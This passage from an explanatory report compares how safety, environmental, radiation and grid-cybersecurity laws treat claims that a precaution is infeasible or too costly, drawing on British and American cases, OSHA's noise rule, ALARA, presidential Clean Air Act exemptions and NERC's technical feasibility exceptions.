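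The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive set out a general duty of safety but did not specify any form of liability, so countries did not have to hold employers liable without fault. According to *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the Court also found that the Commission had not shown how the British defence fell short of the directive.

HSE described the judgment as upholding a key element of British safety law. The judgment left the phrase in place, but mainly because the Commission had argued its case badly. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, wrote that the Commission had not offered a clear enough argument backed by evidence, and warned that the matter might not end there. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that a country may add a cost exception to any EU duty that lacks one.

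### What "feasible" and "best" mean in America

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the textile industry wanted OSHA to show that the benefits of its cotton dust limit justified the costs. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to require this, because the plain meaning of "feasible" is "capable of being done". Other statutes showed that when Congress wanted officials to compare costs with benefits, it said so clearly, according to ELR's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan*. The industry also relied on the act's general definition of a safety standard as one requiring what is "reasonably necessary or appropriate", but the Court would not let those words override the specific instruction about toxic substances.

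Under this reading, cost matters only if it is high enough to threaten the industry. The employer in the earlier example could refuse to spend £130,000 under the British formula, however rich it was. Under *Donovan*, once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can require spending far above the benefit's monetary value, provided the industry can afford it.

In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Supreme Court let the EPA weigh costs against benefits when regulating the intakes that draw river water into power stations for cooling. These intakes kill large numbers of fish, and the Clean Water Act requires them to use the "best technology available for minimizing" environmental harm. Systems that recirculate the water would have protected the most fish, but the EPA declined to require them at existing plants. It estimated they would cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the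 rule it chose. It also allowed weaker limits at plants where the cost of compliance would significantly exceed the benefit.

Environmental groups argued that "best" meant the technology that saved the most fish at a cost the industry could bear. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that it could also mean the technology that did the job most efficiently. Scalia thought *Donovan* did not rule out this reading, because a statute that does not require a comparison of costs and benefits may still permit one.

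Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, partly because the EPA, in counting the benefits, had put a money value on only 1.8% of the affected fish, those that people would have caught for sale or sport. In other fields too, a safeguard's cost can wrongly look grossly disproportionate to its benefits if officials leave out a benefit because nobody has priced it.

Scalia's argument also depended on the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that practice in 2024. *Entergy* still stands, but an agency that reads another statute as allowing it to consider cost can no longer rely on a court to defer to that reading.

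### How cost entered the noise rule

OSHA's 1971 noise rule requires employers to use "feasible administrative or engineering controls" when noise exceeds the legal limit of 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. Engineering controls include quieter machines and enclosures, and administrative controls include moving workers between noisy and quiet jobs. Earplugs and earmuffs are for whatever noise remains. OSHA (2010) prefers these controls because hearing protectors are less reliable, especially over time.

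Employers could appeal citations to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body. OSHA argued there that the cost of quieter equipment mattered only if it would seriously endanger the company's finances. OSHRC rejected this in 1976 and said it would weigh all the costs and benefits. A year later it applied that approach to the food company Castle & Cooke. Engineering controls would have brought the noise within the limit, but OSHRC decided that the hearing they would save did not justify the expense, because the hearing loss would not be life-threatening or, in most cases, seriously debilitating. It never put a value on the workers' hearing or explained how it had made the comparison.

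The Supreme Court then decided *Donovan*. In November 1982 a federal appeals court still upheld the Castle & Cooke decision, reasoning that *Donovan* concerned only toxic substances. A month later, in a case about the shipbuilder Sun Ship, OSHRC (1982) disagreed and applied the Supreme Court's definition of "feasible" to noise as well. Controls were now feasible unless they threatened the employer's long-term profitability and competitiveness. Even then, an employer was not excused if it could not afford them because it had lagged behind its industry on safety.

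That reading lasted until 1984, when OSHRC overruled the Sun Ship decision, pointing to a change in OSHA's policy the previous December. The agency had told its inspectors to accept hearing protectors where they cost less than engineering or administrative controls, unless the noise was especially high. Of the two commissioners in the majority, one thought the noise rule had always allowed for costs and benefits. The other thought "feasible" was too vague to enforce but preferred a cost-benefit test to the alternative. The third commissioner, Cleary, dissented, warning that the decision would virtually remove engineering controls from the rule because earplugs almost always cost less.

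By OSHA's own account, that is roughly what happened. Its inspectors cite an employer for lacking these controls only if the noise is near 100 decibels or the controls cost less than a hearing conservation programme, which combines hearing protectors with training and regular hearing tests. OSHA acknowledged that it therefore rarely issued such citations. It also observed that economists would not call this a cost-benefit test, since it selects the cheaper option. At lower noise levels, an employer only has to show that quieter machines cost more than the programme, however much hearing they would save.

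Comparing costs can produce odd results, as examples in OSHA's technical manual show. An enclosure around a noisy planing machine costs an average of $681 a year. If 100 people work within earshot, a hearing conservation programme costs $39,400 a year, so the enclosure is feasible. If only two people are exposed and the programme costs $419 each, the enclosure still costs less. At that price it would become "infeasible" if only one person were exposed, although that person's hearing would be at just as much risk.

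According to a guideline in the manual, fitting noise controls to existing equipment can cost more than ten times as much as designing them in before construction. An employer that ignores noise when it builds a factory can therefore make noise controls "infeasible" for as long as the machines last. In a more encouraging example from the manual, Colgate-Palmolive had by 2012 spent $2 million on 250 projects that reduced noise exposure for more than 5,000 workers. It spent about $400 per worker, roughly what a hearing conservation programme costs per worker every year.

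In October 2010 OSHA proposed to return to the ordinary meaning of "feasible". Employers would have had to install engineering or administrative controls unless the cost threatened their ability to stay in business, and falling behind the rest of the industry would not have excused them. OSHA planned to change its interpretation of the noise rule and its instructions to inspectors, but not the rule's text. It thought it had this authority because the Supreme Court had held in 1991 that courts should defer to the Secretary of Labor's reasonable reading of a safety standard, not to OSHRC's.

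OSHA initially allowed 60 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 21 March 2011 (OSHA, 2010). It withdrew the proposal on 19 January, two months before that deadline. Earlier that month, the head of OSHA, David Michaels, had met with the offices of Senators Olympia Snowe and Joseph Lieberman after the senators wrote to him. In the US Department of Labor's announcement of the withdrawal, Michaels said that the problem needed more public outreach and far more resources than OSHA had expected, and that the agency was sensitive to possible costs. The announcement also reported that nearly 125,000 workers had suffered significant, permanent hearing loss since 2004.

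The costs that worried employers were real, and a small firm with loud old machines might have struggled to pay them. But the 1983 policy also excused large, profitable companies, because it compared the cost of engineering controls with the cost of earplugs rather than with what the employer could afford.

### As low as reasonably achievable

Critics of radiation rules complain that a cost exception excused too little. Companies, hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials in the United States must keep people's exposure below fixed limits and, below those limits, "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. An international commission on radiation protection recommended an earlier version, "as low as practicable", in 1959. The later wording put more emphasis on what was reasonable.

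ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. On that assumption there is always some further risk to remove, so only the word "reasonably" limits the duty.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, now argues that it failed to. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to reconsider the model and the ALARA standard. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors separately, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 1 July, NRC (2026) proposed removing the phrase from its regulations too.

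The NRC says the test of reasonableness gradually became an expectation that a company would use any available means of reducing the dose, however small the gain. Companies could not tell when they had done enough, and they risked enforcement action if they guessed wrong. The agency's emphasis was different in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA and explained that a company complied by taking reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC says this is still the correct reading, but that practice has moved away from it.

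Its evidence for the drift is thin in places. It says that companies vary widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend well above the value the NRC uses. But under a test of gross disproportion, the law often requires companies to spend more than the benefit is worth. The figures would show excess only if the right value of k were 1, or if companies were spending far more than a higher value would require. The NRC also expects its whole package of changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which seems modest for a rule it blames for sometimes great economic costs. That estimate may miss some of the gains, since the agency could not quantify every effect and is particularly keen to help companies build new kinds of reactor.

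The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which a company must take stronger precautions as doses pass set thresholds. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for exposure were not changing (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The standard limits would stay the same, but workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a cap over several years, and companies could apply for higher limits for members of the public.

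The NRC has not found a safe dose that would make ALARA unnecessary. It still considers the linear model the best available and says there is no scientific consensus on a threshold. It also cites an analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than a dose of 1 rem. Workers may receive 5 rem a year. By the agency's reasoning, a worker can stay within the limit and still run some risk of cancer.

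The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment, according to Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026). Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the rule was still pending a few days before that deadline. NRC officials had earlier said that final rules would come in November, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The thresholds would make it clearer to companies when they have done enough. But ALARA obliges a company to make a cheap reduction in dose even when exposure is already far below the limit. Under the graded approach, that reduction would apparently become optional.

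## Who decides and who must prove it

An employer that estimates a risk at a tenth of its true size will spend far too little on reducing it, and may believe it has complied. Whether anyone notices depends on who decides what is feasible, what evidence they see and which side must prove its case.

### Four deciders

A legislature can let the regulated party decide whether a feasibility exception applies, give that decision to a regulator in advance or a court afterwards, or reserve it for a politician.

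| Who decides | What evidence they see | When a mistake surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| The regulated party | Its own equipment, accounts and trials, with nobody to challenge them | After an accident, a complaint or an inspection, if at all |
| A regulator, in advance | The application, and anything that rivals, suppliers or the public send in | Quickly after a wrong refusal, slowly after a wrong approval |
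| A court, afterwards | Evidence from both sides about one case | Often years after the harm |
| A political officeholder | Whatever officials and applicants supply | When a journalist, a legislator or a court obtains the reasons |

The regulated party usually knows the most about what is feasible. A factory's engineers, for example, know which guard they tried on a machine and why it jammed. But the factory also gains the most from a finding that guards are infeasible, and it may never have to write down its reasons.

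A regulator that decides in advance can compare applicants, as the EPA could when five carmakers asked for an extra year in 1972. But its wrongful refusals are more likely to come to light than its wrongful approvals, because a company that is refused will appeal with evidence, as the carmakers did, while one that is approved has no reason to complain and the people who lose protection may never hear about it. A regulator that dislikes litigation therefore has some reason to approve. Approval in advance also takes staff and time, as American grid regulators found with security exceptions.

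A court can test the evidence better than anyone else on the list, because each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. However, it usually acts after someone has been hurt, and it sees the one workplace that had an accident rather than the many similar ones that did not. This can make a missing precaution look more obvious than it did beforehand.

Politicians can weigh matters that engineers can't, such as whether a country at war could do without a factory's products. That is a good reason to ask them about national security, but not about whether a filter is available to buy.

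### Making the accused prove it

Britain's Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable" but did not specify who had to prove what was practicable. In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968), a man hurt while unloading bales of pulp sued his employer without suggesting any precaution it could have taken. The House of Lords voted three to two to let the claim proceed. The majority thought the employer should have to prove that it could not reasonably have made the workplace safer, because the employer was in a better position to know.

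Parliament then wrote the rule into criminal law. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a person accused of failing to do what was "practicable" or "reasonably practicable" must prove that it was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable, to do more than they did. They have to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, whereas the prosecutor must prove the rest of the case beyond reasonable doubt.

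The leading case on what each side must prove is *R v Chargot* (2008). In 2003 a dumper truck tipped over on a farm in Lancashire and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, in earth. His employer and the main contractor argued that prosecutors had to identify exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords disagreed. The 1974 act requires employers to achieve a result, people's safety, so prosecutors need to prove only that the employer exposed someone to a material risk. An accident will often be enough to show this. The employer must then prove, under the test of gross disproportion, that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

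This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *R v Davies* (2002), reasoning that employers choose to enter a regulated activity and know what they did and why. It also relied on these offences not carrying a prison sentence, but Parliament has since made prison available for most of them, so that reason no longer holds. The point about knowledge seems stronger and still applies, because a prosecutor who had to prove that a precaution was practicable would need to reconstruct the employer's options from the employer's own files.

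Section 40 also gives employers a reason to record, before any accident, which options they considered and what those options would have cost, because they may one day have to justify leaving out a safeguard. But the record might go unread outside the company until something goes wrong.

### The American employer's defence

In the United States, the burden of proof depends on whether the rule contains the word "feasible". OSHA's noise rule requires "feasible" controls, so OSHA must prove that feasible controls exist. Many other safety rules don't use the word and order employers to put guardrails on open floors or guards on saws. Under these rules, OSHA must prove that the employer broke the rule, and the employer must raise infeasibility as a defence and prove it.

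The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody has tested whether an enclosure would quieten a particular machine. Under the American noise rule, OSHA would probably lose because it could not show that the enclosure was feasible, whereas a British employer facing prosecution would probably lose because it could not show that the enclosure was infeasible.

OSHRC, the body that hears employers' appeals, used to insist that compliance be impossible. It relaxed this to infeasibility in *Dun-Par Engineered Form Co.* (1986), a case about missing guardrails on a construction site. It also said that OSHA should have to prove that the employer could have protected its workers in some other way. A federal appeals court reversed that part in 1988, and OSHRC adopted the court's view generally in 1991. An employer must now prove both of these things:

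1. The required measure was technologically or economically infeasible, or would have made necessary work infeasible.
2. The employer used an alternative form of protection, or no alternative was feasible.

OSHA's instructions to its inspectors give the example of an employer who says that a table saw guard is unworkable. The inspector should find out whether the guard makes the work impossible or merely harder, whether it could be used for some cuts, whether the employer has ever tried one, and whether the employer has considered other ways to reduce the danger. An employer who shows that the guard blocks every cut could therefore still lose after doing nothing else to keep the operator's hands away from the blade.

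British law reaches a similar result more directly. An accused employer must show that it could not reasonably have done more, including by taking substitute measures.

### An exemption from the president

The exception in Section 112 of the Clean Air Act works quite differently. The section covers 188 especially dangerous air pollutants, including mercury and benzene. The EPA must set limits that require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account, so it considers feasibility before a limit exists. Companies that need longer to install equipment can ask for an extra year.

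Section 112(i)(4) allows the president to exempt a plant for up to two years, but only if the president determines that "the technology to implement such standard is not ..." and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. The president can renew the exemption for up to two years at a time and must report each exemption to Congress. The clause dates from 1970, and no president used it until 2025.

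Air Alliance Houston's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which a dozen environmental groups filed against the exemptions for coal plants, describes an earlier and much stricter procedure. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025 for plants that sterilise medical products. A plant would have had to show that it could not obtain the necessary technology in time despite its best efforts, that it would probably have to close, and that its closure would probably seriously disrupt medical supplies. The plaintiffs know of no plant that received an exemption this way.

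In March 2025 the EPA, under President Trump, announced that it would reconsider nine sets of limits on toxic air pollution. It invited plants to request presidential exemptions in the meantime, and told them they "need only provide" reasons why technology was unavailable and why national security favoured an exemption. It opened an email address for the requests about a week before the deadline and did not ask for public comments. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, reported on 3,000 pages of the emails and found that the White House had approved more than 180 requests.

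| Industry | Date of exemption | Plants | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | April and July 2025 | 68, then 71 | About a third |
| Chemicals | July 2025 and July 2026 | 50, then 70 | Nearly a quarter at first |
| Sterilisation of medical products | July 2025 | 41 | Nearly 45% |
| Processing of taconite, an iron ore | July 2025 | All | All |
| Copper smelting | October 2025 | 1 | One of two |
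| Coke, a fuel for steelmaking | November 2025 | 11 | All |

Most of these figures appear in Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (August 2026), written by a lawyer who represents the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, in the lawsuits. Court filings and press reports broadly support them. Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which concerns the coke plants, also gives a total of more than 180 plants. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) gives a newer total of 202, and the 20 chemical plants that Trump added in July 2026 account for most or all of the increase.

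Just Security puts 4.6 million people within two miles of plants that were eligible for an exemption, whether or not they received one. Lipton and Joselow count about 3.3 million people within three miles of a plant that received one.

### What the exempted plants could already do

The coal proclamation stated that the necessary technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" that would allow plants to comply by July 2027. The later proclamations use nearly the same words. According to Just Security, none of them explains which technology is missing or which plants need it. The phrase "commercially viable" does not appear in the exemption clause, and using it could change the test from whether equipment is available to whether it is worth buying.

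The new rule had four main parts for coal plants: a limit on arsenic, nickel and other metals, a limit on mercury from plants that burn lignite (a soft brown coal), continuous monitoring of emissions, and stricter standards during startup. Air Alliance Houston names four exempted plants, two in Kentucky and one each in Louisiana and Missouri, that already met every part that applied to them. They did not have to install anything or change how they operated.

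The plaintiffs have an interest in the outcome, but they rely mostly on the EPA's published findings. In 2024 the agency found that only 33 of 296 coal-fired units had to do anything to meet the metals limit, and that 20 of those needed no new capital investment. About a third of the country's coal plants already had the monitoring equipment. The equipment cost about $72,000 a year per unit, about $12,000 more than the periodic tests it replaced. Lignite-burning plants could meet the mercury limit by using more of a chemical they already used.

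The EPA reached a similar view of the metals limit under Trump. According to *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*, NRDC's summary of the coal case, the agency acknowledged when it proposed repealing the rule in June 2025 that all but one of the exempted facilities could meet that limit with their existing controls. The exception was the Colstrip plant in Montana. Colstrip could not comply with the equipment it had but might have been able to with equipment available on the market, so its claim depends on which baseline is used. A regulator that examined each plant separately could have considered that claim on its merits and refused most of the others.

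This evidence shows that a single finding for 68 coal plants was wrong about some of them. To comply fully, some of the exempted plants would still have had to buy equipment, and several others would have had to change how they ran or maintained the equipment they had.

The record on coke is even harder to reconcile with the exemption. In July 2025 the EPA postponed the deadlines for coke plants by two years. Environmental groups sued, and on 2 October the agency signed a notice reversing the postponement. It explained that the available information did not support the conclusion that plants would face "significant immediate compliance challenges". Seven weeks later Trump determined that the technology was not available and exempted all eleven plants.

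Some of the coke requirements hardly involve technology. One requires a trained observer to judge the density of the smoke from a stack every 15 seconds. Another requires plants to measure benzene at their boundaries with small sampling tubes, which four of the six plants it covers had already done for six months in 2022. According to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, many of the duties that the chemical plants escaped were also working practices, such as checking for leaks more often and not putting off repairs.

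Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and concluded that the equipment was readily accessible and that companies had offered little detail to support their national security claims. They also found that Aaron Szabo, a former lobbyist for a medical device trade association, helped handle the requests after he joined the EPA.

### The government's case

The environmental groups and their allies have brought five lawsuits. They argue that the president exceeded the power Congress gave him, and that the exemptions were really a way to suspend rules the EPA wanted to repeal. The Clean Air Act generally forbids the agency to postpone a rule for more than three months while reconsidering it.

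The government argues that the courts should not examine the president's reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act sets out in detail which decisions people can challenge and in which court, and that presidential exemptions are not among them. Because the president must report each exemption to Congress, the department infers that Congress is supposed to supervise them. It adds that an exemption only gives companies more time and takes away nobody's rights.

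The department also argues that the court has nobody to give orders to. Judges generally cannot issue an injunction against a president over a discretionary decision. The plaintiffs therefore named the EPA as well, but the department describes the exemptions as "self-executing", meaning that the EPA does nothing to carry them out, so a court has no EPA action to stop.

Even if a court hears the cases, the department argues that it may check only whether the president's proclamation contains the required finding, not whether the finding is true. The department relies on a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court called claims that an official acted outside any legal power "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

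The plaintiffs reply that whether technology is available is a factual question with a yes or no answer, and that Congress made availability a condition of the power. They also point to another section of the same act, where Congress expressly barred courts from reviewing a different kind of presidential decision. They argue that Congress would not have needed this bar if courts could never review such decisions. The department answers that the bar was useful there because courts can review the permits those decisions affect, and someone might have assumed that courts could review the president's decisions too.

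The government's position on review has real support. The clause applies if the president "determines" that technology is unavailable, rather than whenever it is unavailable, and the Supreme Court has long been reluctant to second-guess decisions that a statute leaves to a president's discretion. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) it held that the general law under which people challenge federal agencies does not cover the president. Similar wording can bind other officials much more tightly. The plaintiffs in the Overton Park case were challenging a cabinet secretary, so the Supreme Court could ask whether he had properly found that there was no "feasible" alternative.

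The suggestion that Congress will act as a check is less convincing. Congress learns of an exemption from a report, but it would normally have to pass a law to cancel the exemption, and the president could veto that law. The department also describes the power as relatively minor because it lasts "at most two years", without mentioning that the president can renew an exemption.

No court had ruled on these arguments by August 2026, when Just Security described them as still in dispute. In the coal case, Judge Paul Friedman paused proceedings in September 2025 because the EPA expected to repeal the rule, and in November he refused to reconsider. The agency told him in February 2026 that it had taken final action, and the case has been on hold since March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. Another judge partly combined the other four cases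 in March so the court could settle their common questions together. Friedman took over those cases in April, and the U.S. Department of Justice filed its brief in May.

The coal plaintiffs may never get a ruling on their challenge. If the repeal stands, the plants will no longer need their exemptions and the case will become moot, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains. The finding that the technology was unavailable would then have supported the exemptions without any court examining it.

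### When the law names nobody

The president's exemption at least comes with a public document. Anyone can read the list of plants, compare it with the EPA's findings and file a lawsuit, even if the lawsuit fails. When an exception doesn't say who decides whether it applies, the party it excuses makes the first decision, often without anyone else knowing.

Under Colorado's 2024 clause on human review, a lender could have sent every appeal to another automated system, and a refused applicant would have seen only the result.

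Under Britain's 1974 act, too, employers decide for themselves what is reasonably practicable, without anyone's advance approval. But under section 40 they may later have to prove they were right, so a careless decision carries some risk even if nobody checks it at the time. The Colorado clause put no such burden on the lender, so the lender's safest course would have been to write down as little as possible about the reviewers it could have hired.

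## What is owed when the exception applies

Under Colorado's 2024 clause, a lender that found human review infeasible would have owed a refused applicant only an automated appeal. Companies that run the North American power grid have worked under stricter terms since 2008. If their equipment cannot meet certain cybersecurity rules, they must provide a substitute safeguard and get outside approval, though the approval requirement is about to end.

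In 2006, FERC, the federal agency that oversees the grid, used its power under federal law to certify a separate organisation, NERC, to write the grid's reliability standards. The standards become mandatory once FERC approves them, and either body can enforce them. Six regional bodies help NERC check compliance. About 1,700 organisations in the United States must follow the cybersecurity standards, but exceptions have lately mattered only to the few hundred whose computer systems could have a high or medium impact on the grid.

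### An alternative obligation

NERC submitted its first eight cybersecurity standards in 2006, and two of them excused companies from requirements that were not technically feasible. NERC's guidance limited technical feasibility to engineering possibility, a "can/cannot" question to be answered from the equipment a company already had.

FERC approved the standards in January 2008, in Order 706, but it wanted much tighter control of the exception. According to FERC's *Order Approving Technical Feasibility Exception Procedures and Ordering Compliance Filing* (2010), Order 706 required utilities to interpret "technical feasibility" narrowly. They could raise operational and safety problems, but not business judgment. Suppose a rule required a controller to lock out anyone who kept guessing passwords. A utility could argue that its controller had no lockout function. If the controller did have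 one, the utility could not argue that switching it on was a poor use of its engineers' time.

Order 706 also described the exception as one "that forms an alternative obligation". A utility that used it had to offer a compensating measure with a "comparable level of security". Industry groups later took this to allow somewhat weaker protection. FERC rejected this reading and said "comparable" meant protecting the grid "to an equal or greater degree" compared with the original rule.

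A false claim of infeasibility does much less harm if regulators can enforce that standard. A utility that exaggerates the limits of its controller still has to protect the grid equally well by other means. Equal protection is hard to judge because there is no common unit for comparing a password lockout with a locked room, so reviewers have to rely on professional judgement.

### The procedure and its grounds

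Order 706 set out what the exception procedure had to include. NERC wrote the details, which FERC approved in 2010 with some changes. It works roughly like this:

1. The utility applies to its regional body and explains why particular equipment cannot comply.
2. It describes the compensating measures it will use.
3. It gives a plan and a date for ending the exception, or justifies having no date.
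4. A senior manager signs off the request.
5. The regional body approves or refuses it.
6. The utility regularly reviews whether it still needs the exception, and reports changes such as a different number of devices.
7. NERC sends FERC an annual report on how utilities are using exceptions.

Approval of an exception protects the utility as well as the grid. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) calls approval a "safe harbor". Auditors do not test an approved utility against the rule it cannot meet, but they check whether it has kept up the compensating measures it promised.

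By 2010, the grounds for an exception went well beyond "can/cannot". A utility could apply if:

- the equipment could not do what the rule required;
- compliance was operationally infeasible, or would harm the grid's reliability more than it helped;
- the utility could not comply by the deadline, for example because equipment or technical staff were scarce;
- compliance would create safety risks that outweighed its benefits;
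- compliance would break another law;
- compliance would require "costs that far exceed the benefits" to reliability; or
- NERC had listed that whole type of equipment as eligible.

Most of these grounds require someone to weigh one harm against another. The cost ground resembles the British test of gross disproportion. It fits poorly with FERC's instruction to ignore business judgment, although comparing a cost with the public benefit differs somewhat from asking what suits the company.

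Utilities rarely request an exception on grounds of cost. Of the 329 exceptions active in June 2024, NERC recorded 294 as "not technically possible", 29 as operationally infeasible and only three as too expensive. But cost plays a larger role than these counts suggest. "Not technically possible" means not possible with the equipment the utility already owns. A new device might comply, but the utility seldom has to argue that buying one would be too expensive. NERC acknowledges that the exceptions exist partly because of the economics of replacing equipment before it wears out.

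Industry groups and NERC also disagreed about who should judge the compensating measures. NERC had left two rules out of the procedure, one about enclosing computer equipment within six walls and the other about installing security patches. Both already let a utility choose a substitute without approval. Industry groups, including the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents electric companies, objected that a utility would not learn whether its substitute was adequate until an audit, perhaps long after adopting it, and that different regions might apply different tests. FERC ordered NERC to put both rules under the procedure, though fifteen years later EEI asked for almost the opposite.

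### What the figures show

NERC's annual figures are an unusually good record of how companies use a feasibility exception. Each year's figures run to the end of June.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with high- or medium-impact systems | 274 | 270 |
| Organisations with exceptions | 95 | 94 |
| Active exceptions | 329 | 329 |
| Devices and systems covered | 10,500 (corrected) | 11,051 |

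NERC reports that the number of exceptions fell significantly with the move to a new version of the standards, which FERC approved in 2013. Many devices presumably stayed in place, so the number of exceptions depends partly on how NERC words its rules and is a poor measure of how much equipment falls short of good security.

The numbers have been fairly stable lately. Only rules for high- or medium-impact systems allowed exceptions, so roughly a third of the organisations eligible in 2024 held at least one. Some exceptions covered far more devices than others. In the Texas region, five exceptions held by three organisations accounted for 84% of all devices covered.

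Regional bodies approved 31 new requests in 2024 and refused two. The requests may have been honest. Many concern a simple fact about a device, and 140 of the 329 exceptions active in 2024 relate to one rule, which requires systems to limit failed login attempts or raise an alert. An engineer can check whether an old device does either. The procedure may also have discouraged weak requests, since a utility had to write down its case and get a senior manager to sign it. Another possibility is that the reviewers would have approved almost any request.

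The reasons for refusal in 2024 make the last possibility harder to dismiss. Regional bodies refused seven requests, two for new exceptions and five for changes to existing ones. Three requests gave the wrong number of devices, two concerned equipment that turned out not to need an exception, one went to the wrong region, and a reviewer refused one by accident. According to NERC's account, no request was refused because a reviewer disputed the claim of infeasibility or thought the compensating measure too weak. Reviewers may have settled such problems informally before deciding, which the figures would not show.

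The figures are even less useful for detecting stretching, because a regulator would need to know when the utility bought each device and whether a compliant one was on sale at the time. NERC's report groups the equipment by function and region, but not by age.

NERC reports that exceptions in the western region rose by 14 in 2024, largely because one organisation obtained several while dealing with an open enforcement action. The organisation may have been properly recording old violations, or it may have found an exception easier than a repair. The report gives too little detail to tell which.

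Even basic counts have been unreliable. One region had counted four organisations as one, and another had counted some organisations twice. In June 2023, NERC's database left more than 3,000 devices out of the total because 40 requests were awaiting a decision. Regulators made these mistakes even though every exception needed approval, and they would know much less about exceptions that nobody had to report.

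### Weak substitutes and missing dates

Even an exception that a utility obtains honestly can do harm if the compensating measure is poor or the exception never ends. The record on compensating measures is mixed. Utilities typically isolate the equipment from other networks, tighten firewalls, restrict physical access and monitor login attempts. These precautions are sensible, and when a utility uses several together, an intruder who gets past one still faces the others.

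However, NERC also reports that utilities implement most of their compensating measures by complying with related cybersecurity standards. If those standards already bind the utility, it owes nothing extra for the exception, so requiring these measures does little to discourage exaggerated claims of infeasibility.

Reviewers from NERC and the regional bodies concluded that the exceptions had not harmed the grid's reliability and that overall security was comparable to what full compliance would provide. These same organisations run the programme and approve the requests, and the report gives no figures on attacks or failures to support the conclusion. According to the report, staff have begun asking more often for evidence that the measures are in place, because the descriptions utilities enter in the database often lack detail.

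Expiry dates have largely disappeared. FERC wanted each exception to have one unless the utility could justify leaving it out, but by 2024 only four of the 329 exceptions had a date, all within the following year. Utilities gave up 44 exceptions during the year, mostly because they had replaced old equipment with devices that could comply, but the total was the same as a year earlier. Without an expiry date, the utility mostly controls when an exception ends, because it can keep the exception for as long as it keeps the device.

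Another NERC standard prevents this from spreading to new equipment. It requires wind farms, solar farms and batteries to keep working through brief disturbances on the grid, and it exempts some plants whose hardware cannot do so. According to the *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies, the exemption covers only units in service by 1 October 2026, and owners must apply within a year of that date. A developer therefore cannot get the exemption by installing inadequate hardware in a new plant.

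A cut-off date doesn't remove all pressure for leniency, though. Many owners of existing plants needed manufacturers' engineers to change settings before the deadline, and there were not enough engineers. NERC therefore issued guidance on when regional staff could use discretion in enforcing the design requirements, along with a form for tracking the cases. The shortage was apparently real, and the form leaves a record, but the guidance creates an informal exception in addition to the one in the rule.

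### From approval to self-implementation

In July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve 11 revised cybersecurity standards, mainly to accommodate virtualisation, in which software creates several virtual computers on one physical machine. NERC also proposed replacing "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements, and adding the new phrase to six requirements that had no such exception.

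An audit worksheet published by NERC (2024) includes a requirement that utilities disable or prevent unneeded network access on each system, "per system capability". Those three words are the whole exception, and NERC did not propose to define them in its glossary.

NERC explained that a utility would not have to meet a requirement if it could show that its system could not do so, and that the utility would choose an equally effective alternative itself. It would no longer have to apply for an exception or report. FERC's September 2025 proposal in the Federal Register noted that utilities would document the limitation and "simply retain the documentation for review".

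Most of the industry supported the change. FERC (2026) summarises the comments in Order 919, issued in March. MISO, which operates the grid across much of the central United States, called the existing procedure lengthy and burdensome. EEI said utilities had to seek approval again whenever they added devices to an existing exception, even if the compensating measures stayed the same, and that this could delay security improvements.

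The earlier figures partly support these complaints. Most changes that utilities reported in 2024 adjusted the number of devices or updated administrative details, such as the contact person, and regional staff can't have learned much from approving those. But utilities submitted only 55 such changes that year, and only 31 organisations dealt with the programme, which is hard to call a great burden on an industry of this size.

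Virtualisation strengthens the complaint. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that a utility may create, copy, move and delete virtual machines as it needs them. Utilities could not easily do this under a procedure that requires approval whenever the number of devices changes. Regulators could fix this and still require approval, for example by approving a type of system once. EEI suggested a similar fallback.

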